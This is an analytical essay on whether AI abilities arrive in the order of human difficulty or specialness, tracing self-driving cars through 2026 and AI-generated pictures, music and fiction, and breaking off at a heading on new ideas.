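# The human benchmark assumption and the order in which AI abilities arrive

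## What the assumption says and how it can be tested

The human benchmark assumption is that the harder or more special an ability is for humans, the later artificial intelligence (AI) will acquire it. In April 2022 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, described a popular form of it in *DALL•E 2*, a post introducing the image generator of the same name, which turned written requests into pictures. He wrote that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would first affect physical labour, then cognitive labour, and then "maybe someday" do creative work. Altman thought this order looked wrong and now expected the opposite, with creative work first and physical work last.

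Altman had held at least part of the old view himself. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023), a Fortune report, compared what he told the same conference in 2014 and 2023. In 2014 he said that a computer doctor would be better than a human at crunching numbers, but that no computer system was anywhere near good at cases that called for "judgment or creativity or empathy". In October 2023 he recalled that people in 2014 thought AI would do robotic and technical jobs very well but would never be "a really great creative thinker".

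Only the 2014 remark dates from before the surprise, and it is narrower than the later recollections. It puts creativity out of AI's reach for the time being but doesn't address whether AI would affect warehouse workers or accountants first. People recalling an overturned belief also have some reason to make it neater than it was. Written forecasts from the period are better evidence, such as the 2013 ranking of occupations by automation risk by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne.

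### Special, hard, or both

Altman explained the old order in a conversation with Bill Gates, transcribed in Wallstreetcn's *全文来了!当比尔·盖茨对话奥特曼* (2024). He puts blue-collar work first, white-collar work second, and "creativity maybe never, but certainly last, because that was magic and human". His reason is about what sets people apart, not about difficulty, and plenty of creative acts are easy, such as making up a bedtime story.

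The assumption has two versions. The specialness version is that abilities people value as distinctively human, such as creativity, will arrive last. The difficulty version is that tasks people find harder will also be harder for AI.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considers the difficulty version a long-standing mistake. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists it among four fallacies, under the name "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard". One of her examples is a rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, who suggested in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or soon. Another is a description of the board game Go by Google DeepMind researchers as one of "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell asks for whom Go is challenging, and borrows the counterexample of charades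 from the psychologist Gary Marcus. People play charades at parties without training, but in 2021 it was far beyond any machine, including those that had beaten the best Go players.

The two versions give different orders for driving, long division, grandmaster-level chess and writing a novel. Most drivers can hold a conversation at the wheel, while many of them would need pencil, paper and perhaps a second try to divide 7,406 by 23. Far more people have finished a novel than have become chess grandmasters. This suggests that driving is the easiest, followed by long division, writing a novel and chess. Ranked from least to most distinctively human, the order seems to be long division, driving, chess and writing a novel. Few people today would say that long division expresses anything about them. Driving takes some judgment about other people, chess has a literature and a tradition of celebrating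 genius, and a novel is close to what Altman meant by magic. Readers may dispute either ranking, but it would be hard to make the two identical.

Moravec's paradox is the claim that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for computers, and vice versa. This is the opposite of the difficulty version.

The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to adult level at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He also offered an evolutionary explanation, which critics dispute. The last column below applies the paradox mechanically to the four tasks, with 1 marking the ability that should arrive first.

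| Task | Difficulty version | Specialness version | Moravec's paradox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Long division | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Writing a novel | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Grandmaster chess | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Moravec's paradox is about how much effort tasks take people and doesn't treat creativity separately, though people often conflate it with Altman's reversal because physical work comes last in both. Telling a bedtime story is both easy and creative, so the difficulty version predicts that machines should manage it early, and the specialness version predicts that they should manage it late. Moravec's paradox also predicts late, but because the task is easy for people. If machines tell decent bedtime stories before they can fold laundry, that is evidence against the specialness version but little evidence for or against the paradox, since both tasks are easy for people.

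The two versions also need different kinds of measurement. Difficulty has fairly natural measures, such as the share of people who succeed or the time a person needs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI systems on long computer tasks, uses time. Specialness is a matter of opinion, and opinions change. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that early AI researchers worked on chess because they thought it was among the hardest things people do and part of what made humans unique. Hardly anyone sees chess that way now that a phone can beat the world champion.

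In August 2022, four months after his post, Altman told the investor Reid Hoffman in an interview that people had come to accept that AI would handle language, images and video, but now denied that it would ever generate new knowledge for humanity. He expected this to be the denial whose failure would most surprise experts. Hoffman published the transcript in *AI for the Next Era*. Because people keep revising their view of what AI can't do, a test of the specialness version has to rank abilities by what people said before machines acquired them. Judges who decide afterwards what counts as special will tend to leave out the abilities machines already have, and then the specialness version can never fail.

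### When an ability counts as having arrived

Comparing the expected order of abilities with the real one requires a date for each ability, and setting a date requires a threshold for when AI has that ability. Elon Musk and others have repeatedly predicted AI that is "smarter than humans", but Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024) found no agreement on what that threshold is. "AI can drive" is also too vague, because it might refer to one car on one sunny afternoon or to a taxi fleet in every large city, and the two can arrive decades apart.

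Four thresholds cover most of what people mean by arrival:

- First demonstration: a system does the thing at all, perhaps once, under conditions its makers chose.
- Parity with people on a test: a system scores as well as people do on a fixed set of questions or trials.
- Unaided operation in ordinary conditions: a system does the work where people normally do it, bad weather and odd requests included, with nobody standing by to take over.
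- Wide use: large numbers of people use the system as a matter of course.

Parity on a test is the easiest of these to put a date on and the easiest to read too much into. By 2021 machines had outscored people on several well-known tests of reading and question answering, which led to headlines that computers now read better than humans. Mitchell objects that the tests covered only a narrow part of reading, that the human scores typically came from online pieceworkers, and that many of the tests let a program score well by picking up statistical patterns in the questions without acquiring the skill the test was named for. Her objection applies to any broad ability measured by a narrow test.

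Wide use is the threshold that matters most to someone choosing a career, but it depends on price, law, manufacturing and trust as well as on what the machine can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that deploying a technology widely enough to reshape the world's economy takes decades, essentially a human lifetime, however exciting the original research result. An ability that needs a vehicle will tend to spread later than one that needs only a web page, even if both start working equally well on the same day.

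The order in which driving and picture-making arrived depends on whether they are dated by first demonstration or by wide use. Waymo, the self-driving car company that began as a Google project, started testing on public roads more than 15 years before AI as Normal Technology published its essay in January 2026, so around 2010 or earlier. The first programs that drew pictures from captions appeared only in the mid-2010s, and they drew badly. Driving was therefore demonstrated first, but picture-making came into wide use first. Within about a year of Altman's post, people all over the world were making pictures with such tools, while driverless taxis ran in only a handful of cities. A defender of the old order can cite the first demonstrations and a critic can cite wide use, without either getting a fact wrong.

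One alternative is to stop giving each ability a single arrival date. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares AI with human skills by describing levels of capability in nine domains, including creativity and manipulation (handling objects). Levels better describe an ability that arrives piecemeal, but deciding which domain came first still requires choosing a level. The practical rule is to set the threshold before looking at the dates and to use the same one for every ability.

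### Scoring an order

With two orderings of the same tasks in hand, one expected and one actual, a rank correlation measures how far they agree. The version used here is Kendall's, named after the statistician Maurice Kendall. Take every possible pair of tasks and check whether the two orderings put the same member of the pair first. Then compute

(agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs.

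The result is 1 when the two orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 on average when they are unrelated.

Four tasks make six pairs. In the table, Moravec's paradox exactly reverses the difficulty version, so all six pairs disagree and the score is (0 − 6)/6 = −1. Suppose someone forecasts the difficulty order (driving, long division, novel, chess) and machines acquire the abilities in the order driving, long division, chess, novel. Only one pair of neighbours, chess and the novel, has swapped, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The difficulty and specialness columns differ by two such swaps, so their score is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33.

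A single task far out of place lowers the score more. Suppose a forecaster expects creative work to come last of four tasks, but it comes first and the other three arrive in the predicted order. Three pairs then agree with the forecast, three disagree, and the score falls to 0.

The threshold problem affects these numbers. By almost any standard, machines managed long division first and grandmaster chess second, but whether driving or the novel comes next depends on what counts as arrival. The specialness column scores 0.67 against events if driving is third and 0.33 if the novel is, so one disputed pair out of six can halve the result.

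A short list can also produce an extreme score by chance. Altman's three kinds of work can fall in only six orders, so a forecaster ranking them at random would get the exact reverse of events one time in six. Even if his 2022 account was entirely right, a score of −1 on three broad categories is weak evidence against the assumption. Longer lists of narrower tasks give much stronger evidence, provided that nobody picked the tasks to suit the answer. AI as Normal Technology describes the proper test of Moravec's paradox as a graph of a sample of tasks, with difficulty for people on one axis and difficulty for AI on the other, but the result depends on which tasks are in the sample. The difficulty version starts to look plausible if the sample includes tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both people and machines, and the deciphering of lost scripts, which neither has managed.

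A rank correlation also doesn't measure how many years a forecast missed by. Suppose a forecaster expects unaided driving in 2020 and a publishable machine-written novel in 2040, but they arrive in 2026 and 2030. Both dates are badly off, but the order is right. In a separate case, a forecaster expects the novel in 2026 and driving in 2027, but driving arrives in 2026 and the novel in 2027. Each date is off by only one year, but the order is wrong.

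Real forecasts also differ in whether they give dates or an order. Mitchell collects several forecasts from 2015 to 2019 of self-driving cars by 2020, including one of 10 million on the road, and none came true. They got the dates wrong, but that doesn't by itself settle whether driving arrived before or after any other ability. Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* opens with a quip by the AI researcher Jack Morris that AI may solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it can reliably plan him a weekend trip to Boston. This gives an order without dates. Testing it would still require deciding how good a weekend has to be, and how often, before the planning counts as reliable.

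The human benchmark assumption is a claim of Morris's kind. It gives the order in which AI abilities arrive but no years, so a test should score the order, and whether a date turns out right or wrong neither supports nor refutes the assumption.

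## The record for driving: when machines could do it and under what conditions

Cars were steering themselves on public motorways by 1995. That year a Mercedes fitted with cameras and computers by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove itself most of the way from Bavaria to Denmark. Two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University also crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did about 98% of the steering while they worked the pedals. Both trips had an alert person behind the wheel, and motorways are simpler to drive on than other roads because they have no junctions, cyclists or oncoming traffic.

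In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose driverless vehicle could cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, none finished, and the best travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. The 2007 contest took place on the streets of a disused air base, where vehicles had six hours to drive 60 miles while obeying California traffic law and driving among other driverless vehicles and cars driven by people. Six of the eleven finalists completed it.

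Driverless vehicles went from covering seven miles of desert to handling four-way junctions in under four years, and this made many people optimistic. But the 2007 streets were easier to drive than ordinary ones, because DARPA had closed them to the public, kept pedestrians away and given the teams a digital map of the road network. Its staff could also halt any vehicle by radio.

Google hired several of the contest's leading engineers and started its own project in 2009. When it announced the project in October 2010, its cars had driven about 140,000 miles on ordinary roads with a trained driver ready to take over. In 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel. The project, by then called Waymo, began charging for rides near Phoenix in December 2018, mostly with an employee still in the driver's seat. In October 2020 it opened driverless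 rides to the general public there, 13 years after the contest at the air base.

### Who was running what in late 2026

By October 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The count depends on how cities are defined. After the September launches in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities, and *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas. The fleet had about 4,000 cars, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027.

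Ridership figures are less certain. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and said in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 a week. Waymo hasn't confirmed Herger's headline figure of 4 million a month, which would be over 900,000 a week. The best recent data come from California, which requires operators to report their numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only about 8% above the previous peak in April. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, 47.9% of them without a passenger.

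Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's. It began a pilot in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors in the cars and started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In August, Bonk (2026) was still hedging about the change in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, so it was either gradual or hard to see from outside. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported that Tesla's count of miles without a monitor rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million on 3 September. By the end of September the count was nearly 2 million, a distance Waymo covers in California in less than six days.

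On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla runs robotaxis without safety monitors, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). All seven are in Texas and Florida. The list includes Miami, though Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said a month later that service would start there soon. He may have meant service with the Cybercab, the two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals that joined the Austin fleet in September.

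Chinese companies separately reached a scale similar to Waymo's. Baidu won permission in August 2022 to charge for rides with nobody in the driving seat in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing, and by October 2025 it was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week. Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid driverless services, and WeRide operates in Abu Dhabi as well as China. In Las Vegas, Uber and Hyundai-backed Motional did not remove the safety drivers from their taxis until December 2026, according to *Self-driving & robotaxis*, a news aggregator from AIAIAI.FYI.

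Driverless trucks lag behind driverless taxis, even though machines first managed to drive on motorways. A loaded truck at motorway speed needs a very long distance to stop, and it can't halt in its lane when the software can't determine what to do, as a taxi on a 25-mile-an-hour street often can. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driving seat in the spring of 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the seat at the truck maker's request. Its rival Kodiak had driverless trucks carrying sand on private roads in the Texas oil fields by early 2025, but at the start of December 2026 it was still finishing the safety case for its first driverless highway runs. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected machines to outdo human truck drivers by about 2027.

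### What "driverless" leaves out

Every taxi service works inside a boundary. Waymo's staff map an area in detail before opening it, and riders can't book a trip that ends outside it. The boundaries are expanding quickly. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, described expansions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within one week. Tesla plans to sell the Cybercab for $29,990, but Levin, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, notes that even privately owned ones will drive only in certain zones.

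Weather sets a second limit. Waymo built its business in places such as Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, where snow is rare or absent. It opened in Denver, where snow is common, only in September 2026, and gradually, to people who had signed up. The next month it let anyone hail a car in three more cities, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). The record of carrying paying passengers through snow is therefore very short.

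Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and it halted them in the spring of 2026 for more than two months. Hubbard found that Waymo's rides in California fell during the pause and recovered as freeway service resumed.

People also watch the cars from an office. SAE, the engineers' association whose definitions most regulators use, distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person advises the car but the software still steers and brakes, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. An assistant might, for instance, confirm that the car may go round a blocked lane. A car at SAE's Level 4 must do all of the driving within its area without relying on a human, including coming to a safe stop when something goes wrong.

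Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides or once every 200 miles. Hubbard points out that the rate per mile didn't change from the previous quarter. A single quarter is too short to show a trend, but growth alone isn't making the remote helpers unnecessary.

Tesla's staff sometimes drive its cars remotely as well as advising them. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said that when a Cybercab gets stuck, employees connect to it and drive it like a radio-controlled car, according to a CNBC account relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng. He said this was one reason private sales were starting slowly, because it would be dangerous to offer the same control to everyone on the internet. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla,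 identifies five crashes in the federal reports in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue on its own. None of the more than 2,700 reports filed by Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a remote operator driving. The reports are evidence that the companies differ, but they can't show by how much because they don't cover remote driving that ends without a crash.

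Far more people use self-driving systems they have to supervise than fully driverless ones. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised system in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. That system can be used on most roads, but the owner has to watch and stay ready to take over. Waymo's cars can drive with nobody inside, but only on roads Waymo has chosen. As of December 2026, no company sold a car that could drive on most roads with nobody inside.

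### Crash rates against human drivers

The most careful published comparison is by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025. They compared crashes per mile, by type and severity, between Waymo's cars and human drivers. The Waymo data covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. The human data came from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways and weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives most.

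Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Crashes with a serious injury or worse were 85% less common, though the margin of error is wide because there were so few. The cars did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types.

Waymo's employees wrote the study, but they used crash reports that the company must file with the federal government and that outsiders can check. Insurance data support the same conclusion. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than with human drivers.

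A more serious weakness is that Waymo chooses its streets and can take its cars off the road in bad conditions, while the human average includes drunk drivers, beginners and old vehicles. The cars also had remote helpers, so the comparison is between human drivers and cars with remote human support. The sample is also too small to show whether the cars kill fewer people. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one over the same distance. These weaknesses don't eliminate a gap of 80 or 90%, but they limit the result to mapped city streets.

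Later figures from California are consistent with the earlier evidence. Hubbard reports 201 Waymo collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters the state has published in this form. The state counts even slight contact as a collision, so this rate can't be compared directly with rates of police-reported crashes.

Tesla's driverless record is too short for a comparison of this kind. The newsletter Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes from May to September 2026 and takes them as a sign of worsening safety. But dividing the crashes by the miles Tesla had announced gives a falling rate for the robotaxis, from roughly 24 per million miles up to late July to 15 in August and 6 in September, though these rates are based on very few crashes. The newsletter has a better case on the supervised system, where airbag crashes off the highway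 rose 186% in a year while subscriptions rose 67%. However, subscriptions don't measure miles driven, and owners have also been using the system more in cities.

### Where the cars still fail

The worst robotaxi failure so far happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over to the kerb, because its software hadn't detected that she was underneath. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis at the end of 2024. Pulling over after a crash is normally right, but almost any human driver would have understood without training why it was wrong here.

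Waymo's recalls have involved less harm, but the situations were just as ordinary. In May 2025 it recalled the software of 1,212 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. That December it recalled about 3,000 more because cars were driving past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Austin's school district had recorded around 20 such passes since the summer, some after Waymo had sent out a fix.

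On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and many did. But the cars also sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many arrived at once that the staff fell behind and vehicles blocked junctions until the company suspended service. Human drivers would have got through the same junctions, though slowly. The failure also shows a limit of the remote-assistance figures, since one request every 200 miles is manageable when requests are spread out but much less so when every car needs help in the same hour.

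In December 2026 Musk told shareholders that before Tesla opened a new area, it had to be sure its cars could handle the hard cases there, including especially dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings. The US road safety agency sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that a car without a steering wheel or pedals meets federal standards.

### What company leaders promised

Many forecasts failed besides the ones Mitchell collected for 2020. The promises below are more specific, and each came from someone with inside knowledge of the work.

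| Date | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people would have access to self-driving cars within five years | In 2017 a few hundred Phoenix residents could ride, with an employee at the wheel |
| August 2016 | Mark Fields of Ford: taxis without steering wheel or pedals, in volume, by 2021 | Ford closed down its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
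| October 2016 | Musk: a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive |
| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars within a few years, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars of all kinds in October 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | A small pilot in June 2025, with monitors |
| July 2025 | Musk: robotaxi service for perhaps half the US population by the end of the year | Seven cities in November 2026 |

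Waymo's 2018 plan is probably the most informative, because the company had the leading technology and came closest to doing what it planned. If it meets its current target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, it will be most of a decade behind its original schedule.

Promises like these are imperfect evidence of what people believed. Musk was selling cars and shares, and in 2016 Tesla told buyers that every car it made already had the hardware for full self-driving. Ten years later, the company skipped a leading shareholder question about upgrades for its older computers while promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). But Ford and General Motors each spent billions of their own money before giving up, which is hard to explain unless the people in charge really thought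 self-driving was close.

These promises show that well-informed people thought self-driving would be easy to finish once the first demonstrations worked, though the missed dates don't test the order in which AI abilities arrive. Tesla's tone has since become more cautious. *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, described the change in July, and by December Musk was telling investors that the taxi business is not easy and that passengers mistreat the seats.

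### Dates for the four thresholds

| Threshold | Most generous date | Strictest date |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 1995, on motorways with a person ready | 2015, on public streets with nobody at the wheel |
| Parity with people on a test | 2023, for injury crashes on mapped city streets | Not yet, if the test includes deaths or snow |
| Unaided operation in ordinary conditions | October 2020, in suburban Phoenix | Not yet |
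| Wide use | 2025 or 2026, in a few cities | Not yet |

November 2007 is the best single date for the first demonstration. The vehicles at the air base had no one inside and had to deal with moving traffic, and a demonstration can count even if its makers choose the conditions.

Nobody has given self-driving cars and people the same standard driving test with a meaningful pass mark, so crash rates are the closest available measure of parity. In December 2023, Waymo's researchers first published a clearly lower rate of injury crashes than that of human drivers, based on 7.1 million miles, and a larger study in 2025 strengthened the finding. So 2023 is a reasonable date for parity on the streets where those cars drive.

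No car or truck had met the threshold by December 2026, though a driverless taxi service with remote help had existed for six years. The threshold requires a vehicle to drive unaided, in bad weather and with nobody standing by. People will argue about the requirement to drive unaided. Someone who has ridden to the supermarket in an empty Waymo in Phoenix could reasonably say that machines can already drive, and human cabbies sometimes call a dispatcher too. But cabbies don't need advice about traffic every 200 miles, and a power cut doesn't leave hundreds of them waiting for help from the same dispatcher.

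Driverless cars aren't widely used yet either, except in a few cities. In California, where Waymo's service is best documented, people drive about 80 billion miles a quarter. Waymo accounts for about one mile in every 2,400, and nearly half of its miles are driven without a passenger. The pace of expansion may depend as much on money as on software. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some smaller businesses took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion.

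## The record for creative work, set beside driving

Psychologists usually call a thing creative if it is both new and valuable. Newness alone is easy to achieve, since almost any random string of letters is new. Margaret Boden, a British philosopher who wrote about computers and creativity for decades, distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as most metaphors do. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted style, such as a new jazz solo over an old tune. Transformational creativity changes the style itself, as Arnold Schoenberg did when he began composing without a key.

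Most paid creative work belongs to the first two kinds. An illustrator who draws a fox for a children's book combines and explores, but doesn't need to start a new movement in art. People who predicted that AI would master creativity last may have been thinking of artists like Schoenberg, but most of the jobs their predictions covered are more like the illustrator's.

### Pictures

Programs drew original pictures long before they could draw what anyone asked for. In the 1970s the painter Harold Cohen built AARON, which composed and drew its own pictures using rules he had written. In 2015 researchers at the University of Toronto built a program that produced tiny, blurred images from captions. OpenAI announced DALL•E 2 in April 2022. That August, Jason Allen won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made using another generator, Midjourney, after hundreds of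 attempts. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander asked about 11,000 people to sort 50 pictures into human and AI work. The typical person got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The largest comparison of quality is in advertising. Jochen Hartmann, Yannick Exner and Samuel Domdey (2025), in *The Power of Generative Marketing*, collected 254,400 ratings of marketing images, and the best AI images beat human-made ones on quality, realism and looks. The researchers then gave the same briefs to professional freelancers and seven image generators, and the best AI images again rated higher, this time on creativity as well. Finally, they ran real banner advertisements, which people saw more than 173,000 times. One AI banner drew up to 50% more clicks per viewing than a human-made stock photograph. Picking the best of several generators favors AI, and a stock photograph is a fairly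 weak comparison, but the best AI images also beat the freelancers' work from the same briefs.

Silvia Rondini and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human and AI Gap in Visual Creativity*. They asked 255 people to rate the creativity of images by artists, by people with no art training and by an AI generator. The artists came first and the untrained people second. The generator came third when people gave it ideas, and last when it had little guidance.

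The difference most likely comes from how much the brief specified. A client who asks for a beach at sunset with the bottle in the foreground has already decided what the picture will show, and the generator only has to produce it well. Rondini and colleagues' least guided condition left much more of that decision to the generator. So AI has matched professionals at producing pictures to a brief, but there is much weaker evidence that it can come up with an idea for a picture worth making.

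The use of AI for creative work grew faster than either kind of quality. OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, and within about a week more than 130 million people had made over 700 million pictures with it, by the company's count.

### Music

Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson programmed a computer at the University of Illinois to compose a string quartet, the *Illiac Suite*, in 1957. In 2020, OpenAI's Jukebox generated songs with singing in a style the user chose, but it needed hours to make one minute of muffled sound. By 2024, the company Suno was turning a typed sentence into a complete song in under a minute.

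*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025) reports a large survey in which listeners preferred Suno's music to the human reference recordings by considerable margins. Those recordings came from MTG-Jamendo, a collection of freely licensed tracks mostly by independent musicians, so Suno was compared with working amateurs and semi-professionals rather than with chart hits.

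*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports a smaller experiment with music meant to calm people down or cheer them up. The AI music was preferred by 51.2% of participants and the human music by 43.1%. But 58.9% said the human music worked better on their mood, while 33.9% chose the AI music. Most participants misidentified the calm songs, with 80.4% taking the human one for AI and 76.5% taking the AI one for human.

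The most quoted figure comes from a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries by the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that participants heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% couldn't tell the difference. Someone tossing a coin for each song would sort all three correctly 12.5% of the time, so a 3% success rate is worse than guessing. Unless the failures include people who declined to answer, many listeners must have thought the AI songs sounded human or the human song sounded artificial.

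But a quick quiz understates what people can hear. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired songs that Suno's customers had made with human songs, some similar and some not. Listeners picked out the AI song more reliably when the two songs were similar, and explained their choices mostly by the voices and technical details. The AI song's flaws were apparently easier to notice when the styles matched.

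Deezer also publishes the best figures on use. It receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), these tracks first made up more than half of a day's uploads in June 2026, yet they account for only 1–3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means that someone used bots to play the tracks in order to collect royalties.

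If the 2025 fraud rate still holds, AI music played by real listeners makes up at least 0.15–0.45% of Deezer's streams. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the share would probably be higher on a service that treated all tracks alike. People also have more of this music in their libraries than they realise. In Wendel (2026), *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 brought at least one such track. One track in a library of hundreds accounts for little listening, so this figure is compatible with the small share of streams.

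### Fiction

In 1976 James Meehan's program Tale-Spin was writing short fables about talking animals. Its plots sometimes went wrong in ways Meehan found funnier than the successes. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 extended a two-sentence opening about unicorns into a passable short news story. At the end of 2022 ChatGPT let anyone get a story on request.

Fiction has the best-designed experiment of the four fields. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with writers who had a master of fine arts (MFA), the usual American degree for literary authors. The models and the writers followed the same detailed content instructions to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated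 general readers compared the passages in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them, and made 10,920 judgments in all.

The AI models competed under two conditions. In the first, the researchers gave them only instructions and examples. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it was to imitate.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Their model divides the odds that readers choose an AI passage by the odds that they choose a human one. Since choosing one means rejecting the other, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds in favour of the AI. An odds ratio of 1.87 therefore means odds of √1.87, or 1.37 to 1, which is a 58% chance of choosing the AI. The rest of this table uses the same conversion.

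| How often readers preferred the AI passage | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained readers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Experts rejected the ordinary AI passages about three times in four, while general readers slightly preferred them. But general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement was 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.41 for the experts. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, partly because fine-tuning removed clichés and other common features of AI prose. A detection program identified 97% of the ordinary AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuning and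 writing cost a median of $81 per author.

The test was a little unfair to the writers, since the fine-tuned model had trained on everything published by the author being imitated, and few people could reread all of Atwood for a 450-word exercise. The writers also had to imitate someone else's style, which isn't what most MFA graduates hope to be good at, and a passage that short barely needs a plot. But the models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. The result is solid evidence that machines can write literary prose, though it isn't evidence that they can write a novel.

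Editors noticed the volume of machine-written work well before its quality. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld stopped taking submissions in February 2023 because it was receiving so many machine-written stories, and that September Amazon limited authors to three new self-published books a day.

### New ideas

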